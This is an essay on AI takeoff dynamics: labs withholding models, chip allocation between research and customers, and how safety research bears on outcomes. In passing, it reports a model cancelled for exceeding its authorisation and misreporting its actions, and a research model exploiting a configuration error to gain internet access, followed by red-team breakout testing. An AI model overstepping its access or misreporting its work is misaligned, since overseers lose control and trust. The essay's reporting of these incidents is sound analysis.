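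Sparse data may explain part of the pattern. If a trend is measured once a decade and speeds up just after a measurement, the next measurement looks like a jump. Outsiders watching a laboratory have the same problem, because they see only its releases.

### Adding up the time withheld

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly far enough to compete with ships on that route. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, given the range, would have been about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. By the time aeroplanes could make the crossing, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that crossing speeds jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier pace, although the speed of aeroplanes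 themselves had not jumped.

In AI, the laboratory's decision to release a system plays the part of the aeroplane's range. Let m be the pace multiplier, the number of years of old-pace progress that the laboratory makes in each calendar year. Let t₁ be the day on which the laboratory first had the ability of its latest public system, and t₂ the day on which it first had the ability of the system it is about to release. The jump on release day is

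J = ∫ m(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

The size of the jump is the total progress the laboratory makes while it withholds its advances, measured in years at the old pace. Four months at the old pace produce a third of a year of progress. At ten times that pace, four months produce 3.3 years of progress, and a year produces ten.

A jump requires the laboratory to release a long stretch of progress at once, either because it releases rarely or because it suddenly stops holding improvements back. A constant delay isn't enough. If a laboratory released each improvement exactly four months after making it, outsiders would see the same smooth curve as the staff, four months late. With research moving at ten times the normal pace, they would be behind by 3.3 years of normal progress, but they would never receive all of that progress at once.

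The pace of progress would also rise during the delay. In Chan and colleagues' case, it rises from about three to ten times the old pace over the last four of the 17 months. Those four months add 1.8 years of progress, half of the 3.6 years added over the full 17 months, because the pace is much lower for most of that period.

The *Takeoff Forecast* from the 2025 scenario AI 2027 implies a much larger jump. It forecast that AI would go from matching the best human AI researchers to vastly surpassing them between July and November 2027, with the pace multiplier rising from 25 to 250. It estimated that human researchers alone would have needed 19 years to make the same progress. A laboratory that released nothing in those four months would then release 19 years of progress at once. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

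A year of progress also doesn't always add the same amount of usefulness. If software efficiency triples in a normal year, it improves 39-fold in 3.3 years and 59,000-fold in ten. A laboratory moving at ten times the normal pace would make ten years of progress in one year, but it may run out of room for improvement before then.

### How large a jump has to be to count

The best-known measure of technological jumps comes from AI Impacts. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention then reaches 800 units. The 200 extra units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, but five years passed, so the jump is 95 years.

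If a laboratory withholds four months of progress at the old pace and then releases it, subtracting the elapsed time gives a score of zero, because the release only brings the public back to the trend. The table applies both measures to the cases above.

| Pace during the time withheld | Time withheld | Progress released at once | Jump after subtracting elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 months | 0.33 years | 0 |
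| Rising from threefold to tenfold | 4 months | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Tenfold | 4 months | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| Tenfold | 12 months | 10 years | 9 years |
| Rising from 25-fold to 250-fold | 4 months | 19 years | 18.7 years |

AI Impacts counted a jump as moderate if it equaled between ten and a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equaled a hundred or more. A laboratory that worked at ten times the old pace and withheld its results for a year would cause a jump of nine years, just short of moderate, because one year of progress was expected anyway. To reach ten years, it would have to withhold them for a little over 13 months. At 25 times the old pace, five months would be enough, and at 250 times, about two weeks.

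A jump of three years could still matter a lot. The threshold suits a study that includes pyramids and sailing ships, whose records go back centuries. AI has a much shorter history and, on the few measures AI Impacts checked, a smoother one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. It also compared AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 made neural networks popular, with the two previous years of its competition and found no such jump. Grace found the chess trend so smooth that a point four years ahead of it was "eye-catching".

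AI Impacts found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends, but it had looked for trends that were likely to contain one, and many of the jumps stood out only against unclear earlier data. Its report *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* covers AI with roughly human-level general ability. In it, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a large jump as quite low and finds the arguments that AI is an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so. These estimates concern how often a single invention jumps ahead of the trend. A laboratory can produce the same jump for outsiders by keeping a series of ordinary inventions to itself, so the low rate is less reassuring if laboratories might hoard their progress.

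After two jumps in a row, AI Impacts starts a new trend at the faster pace. If a laboratory ran at a steady tenfold pace and released its best system once a year, its first two releases would score nine years each, but the third would score about zero because the tenfold pace would by then be the trend.

The size of a jump also depends on what people expected. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one extends the earlier growth in ship size as a straight line or an exponential curve. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and by that trend it was only 11 or 13 years early. Outsiders who knew how fast a laboratory's research was speeding up could likewise predict much of what it was about to release.

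### Redirecting effort from research to everything else

Automation could reach other occupations abruptly even if laboratories released every model the day they finished it. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka says he thinks everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Until that effort brings diminishing returns, he sees little point in automating other jobs, except to raise capital or earn money.

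He infers that AI research will become automated fairly steadily. Laboratories work on this constantly, so it would be odd if large, easy gains remained. Where progress is slow, the problem is probably hard. Slow progress in automating teaching, by contrast, may mean only that few people at the laboratories have tried.

Laboratories that have automated their own research can put far more labour into automating other work, such as teaching and fiction writing. Suppose that automating most of a teacher's desk work would take one engineer 2,000 years. A hundred engineers would need 20 years, while ten thousand AI engineers of the same quality would need about ten weeks if they could divide the work perfectly. Teachers who had seen little change for years would then see most of their desk work automated within one school term.

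Paleka expects that for a year or two, public models will be "severely underelicited" on tasks unrelated to AI research, meaning that better instructions, tools or some further training could bring out abilities they nearly have already. In Reed's account, AI instead lacks the practice that a job requires. If Reed is right about teaching, ten thousand AI engineers would still have to wait for lessons to happen in real classrooms, and automation would be less abrupt.

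The argument also depends on how much AI improves at jobs nobody is training it for. Paleka writes that between 2019 and 2023, laboratories trained ever larger models on broad data from the internet, and the models improved at all kinds of tasks. Since then, improvement has come more from carefully chosen data and practice tasks, so models have improved at the skills developers targeted. He expects training on practice tasks to start carrying over to other work somewhat more, but less than the earlier training did, because the remaining skills have less in common. If they have a lot in common, AI will get better at teaching as it gets better at AI research, and there will be less of a backlog to clear.

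The products of late 2026 only partly fit the theory. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, as a model for complex professional projects such as building financial models, with better slides, documents and spreadsheets. A laboratory focused only on research would have no reason to improve slides. Paleka's exception for earning money covers this, but the exception is large, since finance, law and administration all pay well. His argument is more convincing for work that brings laboratories little revenue, so fiction writing may be a better example than accounting.

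### How both routes look in economic output

A takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Suppose AI could do 11% as much work as all people together in year two, 33% in year three, 100% in year four and 300% in year five, so that its ability triples steadily each year. If everybody used each new system immediately, the takeoff would barely count as slow, by the arithmetic given earlier. Now suppose the laboratory releases nothing until year five, and everybody then adopts the system within months. Output, which had been growing by about 3% a year, quadruples in the year of release, so the takeoff counts as fast.

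Redirecting a laboratory's effort can have the same result. AI research is a tiny part of the world economy, so automating all of it adds almost nothing to output directly. If the laboratory then spends a year automating everything else, and firms adopt the automation as fast as the laboratory develops it, output could double within that year without first having doubled over four years.

Whether ability jumped in this second case depends on the definition of ability. Davidson counts AI as readily able to do a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and would take less than a year once organisations made it a priority. By that definition, AI can do the teacher's desk work as soon as the laboratory could automate it in ten weeks, even if the laboratory never starts. Ability therefore does not jump when the laboratory turns to teaching, though the teacher might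 still see a sudden change.

A more graded version of the test compares the time each doubling of world output takes with the time the next one takes. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if one doubling takes at least four times as long as the one after it, and slow if the ratio is two or less. In his table of economic history from 5000 BC, no ratio is above 2.7, though AI Impacts found there may have been one above four around the start of farming. The most recent doubling took about 19 years. In the example of the withheld system, output doubles twice in a year, so the ratio is about 38. Davidson's best guess was that there would be a couple of ratios of three or four, and he put the chance of one above eight at more than 20%.

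Whether takeoff counts as fast can also depend on how the laboratory's internal work is valued. In the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a commenter writing as the test's author thinks takeoff will probably be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others, depending on how one values AI research relative to other cognitive work. Suppose a laboratory runs the equivalent of 20 million researchers. At $1 million each, a plausible salary for a leading AI researcher, their work is worth $20 trillion a year, a fifth of a world output of $100 trillion. At $30,000 each, it is worth $0.6 trillion. National statisticians usually value research that a firm does for itself at cost, which might be very low for AI researchers. A large economic change could therefore be under way in a laboratory while hardly any of it appears in the official figures.

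The same commenter first put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% and later raised it to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the dividing line between fast and slow. He thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends heavily on how one values speculative investments in AI. A laboratory that puts research first would earn less from customers in the meantime, which makes the lower revenue range more likely.

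### How long laboratories withheld models in 2026

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In late September, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done.

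GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. If it was at least as capable as the cancelled model, people outside the laboratory waited seven weeks for that level of ability, plus however long GPT-6.1 Astra had already existed. Compared with the October plan, the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks.

Seven weeks at the old pace is 0.13 years of progress, and at ten times that pace it would be 1.3 years. But OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems for part of the autumn, and Bloomberg reports that it had only recently resumed. The safety problems that delayed the release also slowed the progress that would have accumulated during the delay.

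The release looked like an ordinary update. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model beat GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. It also gained 6.2% on a test of professional work. These scores don't convert into years of progress, but they don't look like the result of a jump of several years.

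In a more striking case, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal mathematics model had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which had been an open question for about 90 years. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set the model to work after hearing rumours on 1 September, and its agents finished in about 88 hours.

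On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the same model had produced. The model was still unreleased, so the lag was at least five weeks. If its abilities first reached customers in GPT-6.2 Astra, the lag was at least eleven weeks. There may also have been a jump inside the laboratory, since OpenAI described a "step change" in the model's performance, but a company's own description is weak evidence.

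Outsiders also can't easily check how capable a withheld model is. OpenAI said that almost every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. A computer-checked proof is good evidence that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much help the model had. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted.

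The lag for Claude Mythos Preview differed between groups, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations while everybody else waited for a later model. With staged access, groups experience the jump at different times, and some of those who get access early can warn the rest. But the public may still face just as large a jump at general release.

The lags that can be dated are at least five to seven weeks. At twice the old pace, a laboratory would make in seven weeks the progress that used to take about three months, which is hardly a discontinuity. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not to gain a research lead. A laboratory that benefited from keeping its best model to itself might wait much longer.

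### What makes the jump smaller

A competitor's releases can remove most of the jump. Suppose one laboratory withholds a year of progress at a tenfold pace, while a competitor follows two months behind and releases its best system every month. Each of the competitor's releases gives outsiders about ten months of progress at the old pace. When the first laboratory releases its system, it is about 1.7 years of old-pace progress ahead of what outsiders already have, rather than ten. If both laboratories withhold their systems, competition does not reduce the jump.

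Public models from different companies were close in capability in late 2026. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam. Public scores don't show how close the companies' unreleased models were, and the mathematics results are ambiguous on this point.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a breakthrough on related problems on 15 August, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents finished. They had made extensive use of Claude and of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, so models other than the one OpenAI withheld could help experts reach similar results first. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and the pair had worked on the problem for almost a year, while OpenAI's agents took 88 hours. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on drafts the pair had entered into its coding tool. He says OpenAI told him the model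 did not look up user data but didn't answer the question about training. If OpenAI did train on the drafts, the 88 hours would exaggerate how far ahead the model was.

A few days before OpenAI's October release, Meta reported that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems. That is far fewer than OpenAI claimed, and the mathematicians did part of the work, but anyone could use Meta's model.

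Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit the jump in the same way as long as they keep up, but a gap of a few months may grow. Suppose the best open model is four months behind when a laboratory begins working ten times faster. If the open model's developers continue at the old pace, after a year they are behind by more than nine years of work at that pace. They could close part of the gap by copying published methods or by training on a leading model's answers, unless the laboratory withholds both its methods and its model.

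Once the laboratory releases a model that is good at AI research, rivals and open-model developers can use it to speed up their own work, where its terms and safeguards allow. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. Regular releases of such models would help others keep up, making later jumps smaller.

Leaks have a similar effect, depending on what leaks. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model's full abilities. Rumours reveal much less, but they spread fast, and knowing that something is possible is a good reason to attempt it. Seventeen days after Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems, and it responded by trying such problems itself.

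Slow adoption spreads out the effects of a jump in available ability without making the jump itself smaller. If firms had taken five years to adopt the withheld system in the example above, and AI had stopped improving meanwhile, output would have grown by about 32% a year. It would have doubled well within four years but never within one, so the takeoff would have counted as slow. The Navier–Stokes proof may be an extreme case of a jump with delayed effects. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical applications may be years away, if they ever come.

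Physical equipment limits the effects even if everyone adopts AI immediately. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold until there is more equipment or better technology. Output could still double within a year, but a laboratory couldn't raise it much further at once by releasing a far more capable system than the one in the example.

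## Why a laboratory would put research before products, and what pulls it back

How a laboratory divides its chips between research and customers affects how suddenly AI arrives for everyone else. A laboratory can release years of progress at once only if it has first made that progress, and chips running its experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Anthropic runs all its computing power as one pool shared by research, training and customers. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

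### Reasons to put research first

The gains from research compound through the software feedback loop, but revenue also compounds, since a laboratory can spend it on chips that earn more revenue. Compounding is therefore a reason to put research before products only if the gains from research compound faster than revenue.

A lead over rivals might also be worth more than the revenue a laboratory gives up to get it. If the first laboratory to automate its research got so far ahead that nobody could catch up, its sales in the year before would hardly matter. Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as presenting a core business plan of using AI to build better AI. But a company selling shares has a reason to make its research sound decisive, and leads have so far been short. Epoch AI expects the leading models' capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

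Epoch AI points out that companies at the frontier also have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which of many plausible research directions work. Competitors who learn the answer can skip some of those experiments. Automated research might make a leader's advantage last longer, but the leader would have to give up revenue before knowing whether it had.

Jenner's point that training runs keep getting more expensive while the effort of using AI stays roughly constant also applies to products. Adapting a model to insurance claims takes about the same effort however much the model cost to train, and that effort can earn more with a better model. The point therefore favours research over products only when combined with Jenner's other points, such as that a laboratory needs nobody's permission to automate its own work.

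Jenner also suggested that the case for investing in AI might eventually become so obvious that laboratories could raise money without releasing more products. Some companies have tried this. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The Information reported in 2026 that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million to pursue self-improving AI. These sums are small by the standards of the leading laboratories. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, so $650 million would have covered about a month of that spending.

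### What customers provide

The leading laboratories need customers to pay for most of their chips. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, less than two-fifths of its spending. The company plans for customers to cover a much larger share. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a presentation in which OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue between 2026 and 2030, against spending of $856 billion on computing and $262 billion on everything else. Customers would cover three-quarters of that spending, and investors and lenders would supply the remaining $278 billion.

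A laboratory that neglects its customers can lose them quickly. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and the company warns in its prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

Good products also require research, so research and products compete less than they seem to. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Revenue therefore rose by almost 150% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its competitors', though he mentions claims that the season played a part. If he is right, a laboratory that neglects research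 loses sales within months.

Market pressure can change what a laboratory researches as well as how much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. A larger run would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of strong market pressure. But OpenAI probably used more computing power to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments, so it seems to have hurried the product without cutting research.

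Customers also supply data. If Reed is right that AI can learn most jobs only by doing them, the systems of a laboratory without customers would not get the practice they need. This would hold back broad capabilities more than narrow ones, so a laboratory that cared only about automating its own research could go without customers for a while.

Some products might speed up the laboratory's own research later. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. A laboratory that sold AI to chip designers would give up some of its own experiments, but it might get better chips in a few years.

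Jenner said he didn't know what a laboratory would do if its AI could earn hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars by automating jobs. It might take the money, or it might ignore it and keep scaling. He said his view of AI's effect on the economy depended heavily on the answer.

Taking the money from customers would normally be the best way to keep scaling. A trillion dollars is more than OpenAI plans to spend on computing between 2026 and 2030. A laboratory would have a reason to refuse the money only if it couldn't buy chips with it soon enough, or if serving customers would use chips that were worth even more in research.

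### A toy model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when each of these conditions holds. It doesn't estimate what any laboratory should do.

A laboratory uses a share s of its chips for research and the rest for customers. It spends its revenue on more chips. If it used every chip for customers, its stock of chips would grow at a continuous rate ρ (rho). If it used every chip for research, its software efficiency would grow at a rate g. Effective compute, the number of chips multiplied by software efficiency, then grows at

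ρ(1 − s) + g × s^λ

Here λ applies to chips, as it did earlier to researchers. If λ is 0.5, halving the share of chips used for research slows software progress by only 29%.

Moving a chip from customers to research always costs the same amount of growth, but it gains less the more chips research already has. The best research share is the one at which the gain equals the cost:

s = (λg/ρ)^(1/(1 − λ))

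If the formula gives more than 1, the laboratory should use every chip for research. With λ = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and g = 1.1 (software becomes three times as efficient each year), the best share is about 0.47. Doubling g raises the best share to 1.

| Share of chips used for research | Effective compute after a year, g = 1.1 | Effective compute after a year, g = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
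| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.47 | 3.2 times | 6.9 times |
| 0.75 | 3.2 times | 8.2 times |
| 1 | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |

At the lower g, the choice hardly matters. A laboratory that abandoned its customers would have 3 times its starting effective compute after a year, compared with 3.2 times with the best split. Fear of a rival could easily outweigh such a small difference.

In this model, research should get every chip once software progress, g, reaches ρ/λ, which is 1.6, or about 45% above its starting value. A modest acceleration could therefore give a laboratory a reason to move chips from customers to research well before its research was ten times as fast. But the result is sensitive to λ. At the original g, the best share of chips for research is 0.28 if λ is 0.3 and 0.88 if λ is 0.7.

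Better AI can also earn more per chip, which raises ρ. If ρ and g both double, the best share stays at 0.47. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so the incentive to use chips for products has been growing too. If Erdil and Barnett are right that broad automation is worth far more than automated research, that incentive could grow much further.

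The trillions in Jenner's question correspond to a high ρ. If ρ were 3, the best research share would be only 3% at the original g, and software would have to improve about five and a half times as fast before the laboratory should stop selling. On these numbers, the laboratory would take the money at first but might refuse it later if software progress sped up enough.

But no laboratory could keep buying chips at that rate. A ρ of 3 means about twenty times as many chips each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of that stock at the end of 2025. A company that started from there and grew twentyfold a year would need all the world's AI chips in a little over a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the world's stock, which caps ρ at about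 1.2. Research should then get every chip once g is a little over twice its original value. Trillions in revenue would therefore give a laboratory a reason to keep serving customers mainly while it could still use the money to buy more chips.

Chips also take time to arrive. Anthropic links its recent revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If chips arrive 15 months after the laboratory earns the money for them, its stock of chips grows at a rate x that solves x = ρ(1 − s) × e^(−1.25x). With the original numbers, this delay raises the best research share from 0.47 to about 0.83. A laboratory that expected a decisive lead to emerge within a year would put everything into research, because chips bought with new revenue would arrive too late, unless it could rent chips at short notice. Anthropic does rent some this way, but it usually pays more per unit.

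### What outside money changes

It might seem that a laboratory with generous investors can afford to ignore customers. In the model, this depends on what the investors pay for:

- If they provide the same money however the laboratory uses its chips, growth rises by the same amount at every split. The best research share stays at 0.47, because revenue still buys additional chips.
- If every dollar of revenue attracts another dollar from investors, ρ doubles to 1.6. The best research share falls to 0.12.
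- If they reward research progress, and their money adds 0.5 × s^0.5 to the growth of the chip stock, research is worth as much as if g were 1.6. The best share is then 1.

The model also assumes that the laboratory keeps the chips it has. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so they would lose it if they stopped paying rent. Outside money can keep a laboratory running without revenue, even if it doesn't change the best split.

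By the end of June 2026, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it raised about $79 billion by selling shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing contracts with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers had delivered. Together, these sums would pay for about two years of those contracts. Anthropic could neglect its customers for a while, but most of the contracts don't let it cancel if revenue is lower than expected.

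OpenAI has less room to put research before products. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028, according to its financial model. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

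Anthropic's share sale is poor evidence that investors would pay for research alone on the same scale, because they were buying into a company with fast-growing sales. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Demand for the shares was strong. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that orders were nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, during a broad fall in technology shares. But Moran also quotes an investment manager who thinks the market may be moving on from paying for computing power "at any cost" to judging what it achieves.

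Public shareholders may also make it harder to put research first. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts tension between investors' demands for financial progress and Anthropic's plans for innovation, though it doesn't expect the company's product plans to change suddenly. Shareholders can't outvote the founders on normal matters. Mowshowitz explains that the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. But shareholders can refuse to buy new shares, and Anthropic may need the money because it has roughly $800 billion of computing contracts.

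### How laboratories divided their chips

Laboratories seldom publish how they use their chips, so the best figures come from press reports, filings and estimates. According to press reports that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split between research and serving users. Its figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before selling shares in January 2026. Tom's Hardware worked out Anthropic's split from Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's revenue figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the table, research includes training.

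| Laboratory and period | Revenue | Research share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | about 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | at least 66% |

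The first four rows suggest that laboratories begin by using their chips for research and give customers a larger share as sales grow. This pattern would be natural even for a laboratory that strongly preferred research, since a company with few customers has little else to do with its chips.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of computing spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though revenue rose fourteenfold in a year. Spending on serving customers still rose 2.3-fold, and each dollar of it brought in much more revenue, so customers got more while research grew even faster. Research also makes models cheaper to run. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because of better efficiency. Such savings free chips for whichever use the company prefers.

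Anthropic could probably have sold more. It says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, of which about $4.50 remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If one more dollar of serving had earned as much, moving that dollar from research to serving customers would have paid for $4.50 of additional computing later. Anthropic still used at least two-thirds of its computing power for purposes other than serving paying customers.

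That is the best evidence so far that a leading laboratory puts research ahead of some sales, though the customers it turned away may have been worth less than its average customer. Demand also varies during the day, so research may use chips that customers need only at busy times. The research share includes staff use of Claude and the training of the models Anthropic will sell next, so a laboratory that cared only about future revenue could choose the same split.

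The toy model can't settle the matter either, because it gives almost the same growth for any research share between a quarter and three-quarters, a range that includes every OpenAI and Anthropic figure in the table.

Spending on computing for both research and customers has grown so quickly that either use can receive a smaller share of the budget and still get more money. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. If OpenAI had split its budget evenly between research and customers in 2025, then given research 80% in 2026, the budget for customers would still have risen by about a fifth.

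AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a similar pattern at the leading laboratory in 2027. Most of its computing power goes to experiments, artificial training data and AI systems that do research, while the share for outside customers falls to about 20%. Customers still get more than twenty times as much computing power as in 2024. By mid-2026, Anthropic was already close to the forecast share, with at most 27% of its computing power going to paying customers. A laboratory can therefore put research first and still expand its products every year. Outsiders would see the products improve and might not realise how much more computing power was going into research.

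These figures don't show whether laboratories tried to automate many kinds of work or mainly their own, because total research spending includes work on slides as well as work on training methods. They therefore can't be used to test Paleka's claim that laboratories are serious about automating only AI research, since that claim is about the aims of their research.

### When safety interrupted research

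In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It resumed training on 1 October, after fixing the flaws the agents found.

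The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's 11-day pause in training also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI stopped the work that a laboratory racing to automate its research would most want to protect. It had also accepted restrictions on its research in the summer, and it gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. In these cases OpenAI put safety ahead of both research and products.

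A short pause loses little progress while research moves at its old pace, since 11 days is about 3% of a year. If research were moving ten times as fast, an 11-day pause would lose nearly four months of progress at the old pace, and a rival that kept going would gain all of it. The September pause is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do once its research had accelerated.

When Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that the systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the company won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. The promise and this reading are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model it distrusted but wouldn't fall behind its rivals just to give safety research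 more time. In a close race, though, if Anthropic distrusted its best model, it might have to choose between holding that model back and keeping up with its rivals.

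## Which consequences depend on AI safety research

A laboratory that holds back a model it distrusts falls less far behind if it can quickly find and fix the model's problems. Finding and fixing such problems is the purpose of safety research, the part of AI research that aims to make systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't. Jenner thought some consequences of a fast or slow takeoff depend more on this research, or on AI research in general, than on the whole economy.

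Suppose insurers, hospitals and factories use AI to exactly the same extent in two worlds. In one, safety researchers complete three years' worth of work before anybody builds an AI system capable of taking over the world. In the other, they complete six months' worth. Any consequence that differs between the two worlds depends on safety research. The number of accountants who have lost their jobs by then doesn't depend on it, because that number is the same in both.

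### Putting consequences to the test

The clearest case is whether researchers solve the main safety problems before the first dangerous system exists. If that takes two years of work, they succeed in the first world and fail in the second, even though people outside the laboratories might not have noticed any difference beforehand.

The more a new AI system differs from earlier ones, the less researchers can learn about it from them. If a laboratory works at ten times the old pace and trains a major model every three months, a fix that worked on one model has to work on a successor that is ahead by 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. If the laboratory trained a new model every month, each step would be only ten months. It could train models this often without releasing any of them, so neither the size of the steps nor the time safety researchers get with each model depends on the economy.

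But smaller steps also mean more steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next is safe. If each of those judgements had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten would all be right would be about 60%. With thirty steps, each judgement would need a 98.3% chance of being right to reach the same 60%. Making the steps a third as large therefore helps only if it makes each one less than a third as risky.

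Customers can reveal some faults that a laboratory's own tests miss. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching the failure, while customers would encounter it about 100 times in 100 million conversations. Learning from earlier systems therefore depends partly on customers using them. A laboratory could simulate customers with AI systems instead, if it had enough spare chips and the simulation was realistic.

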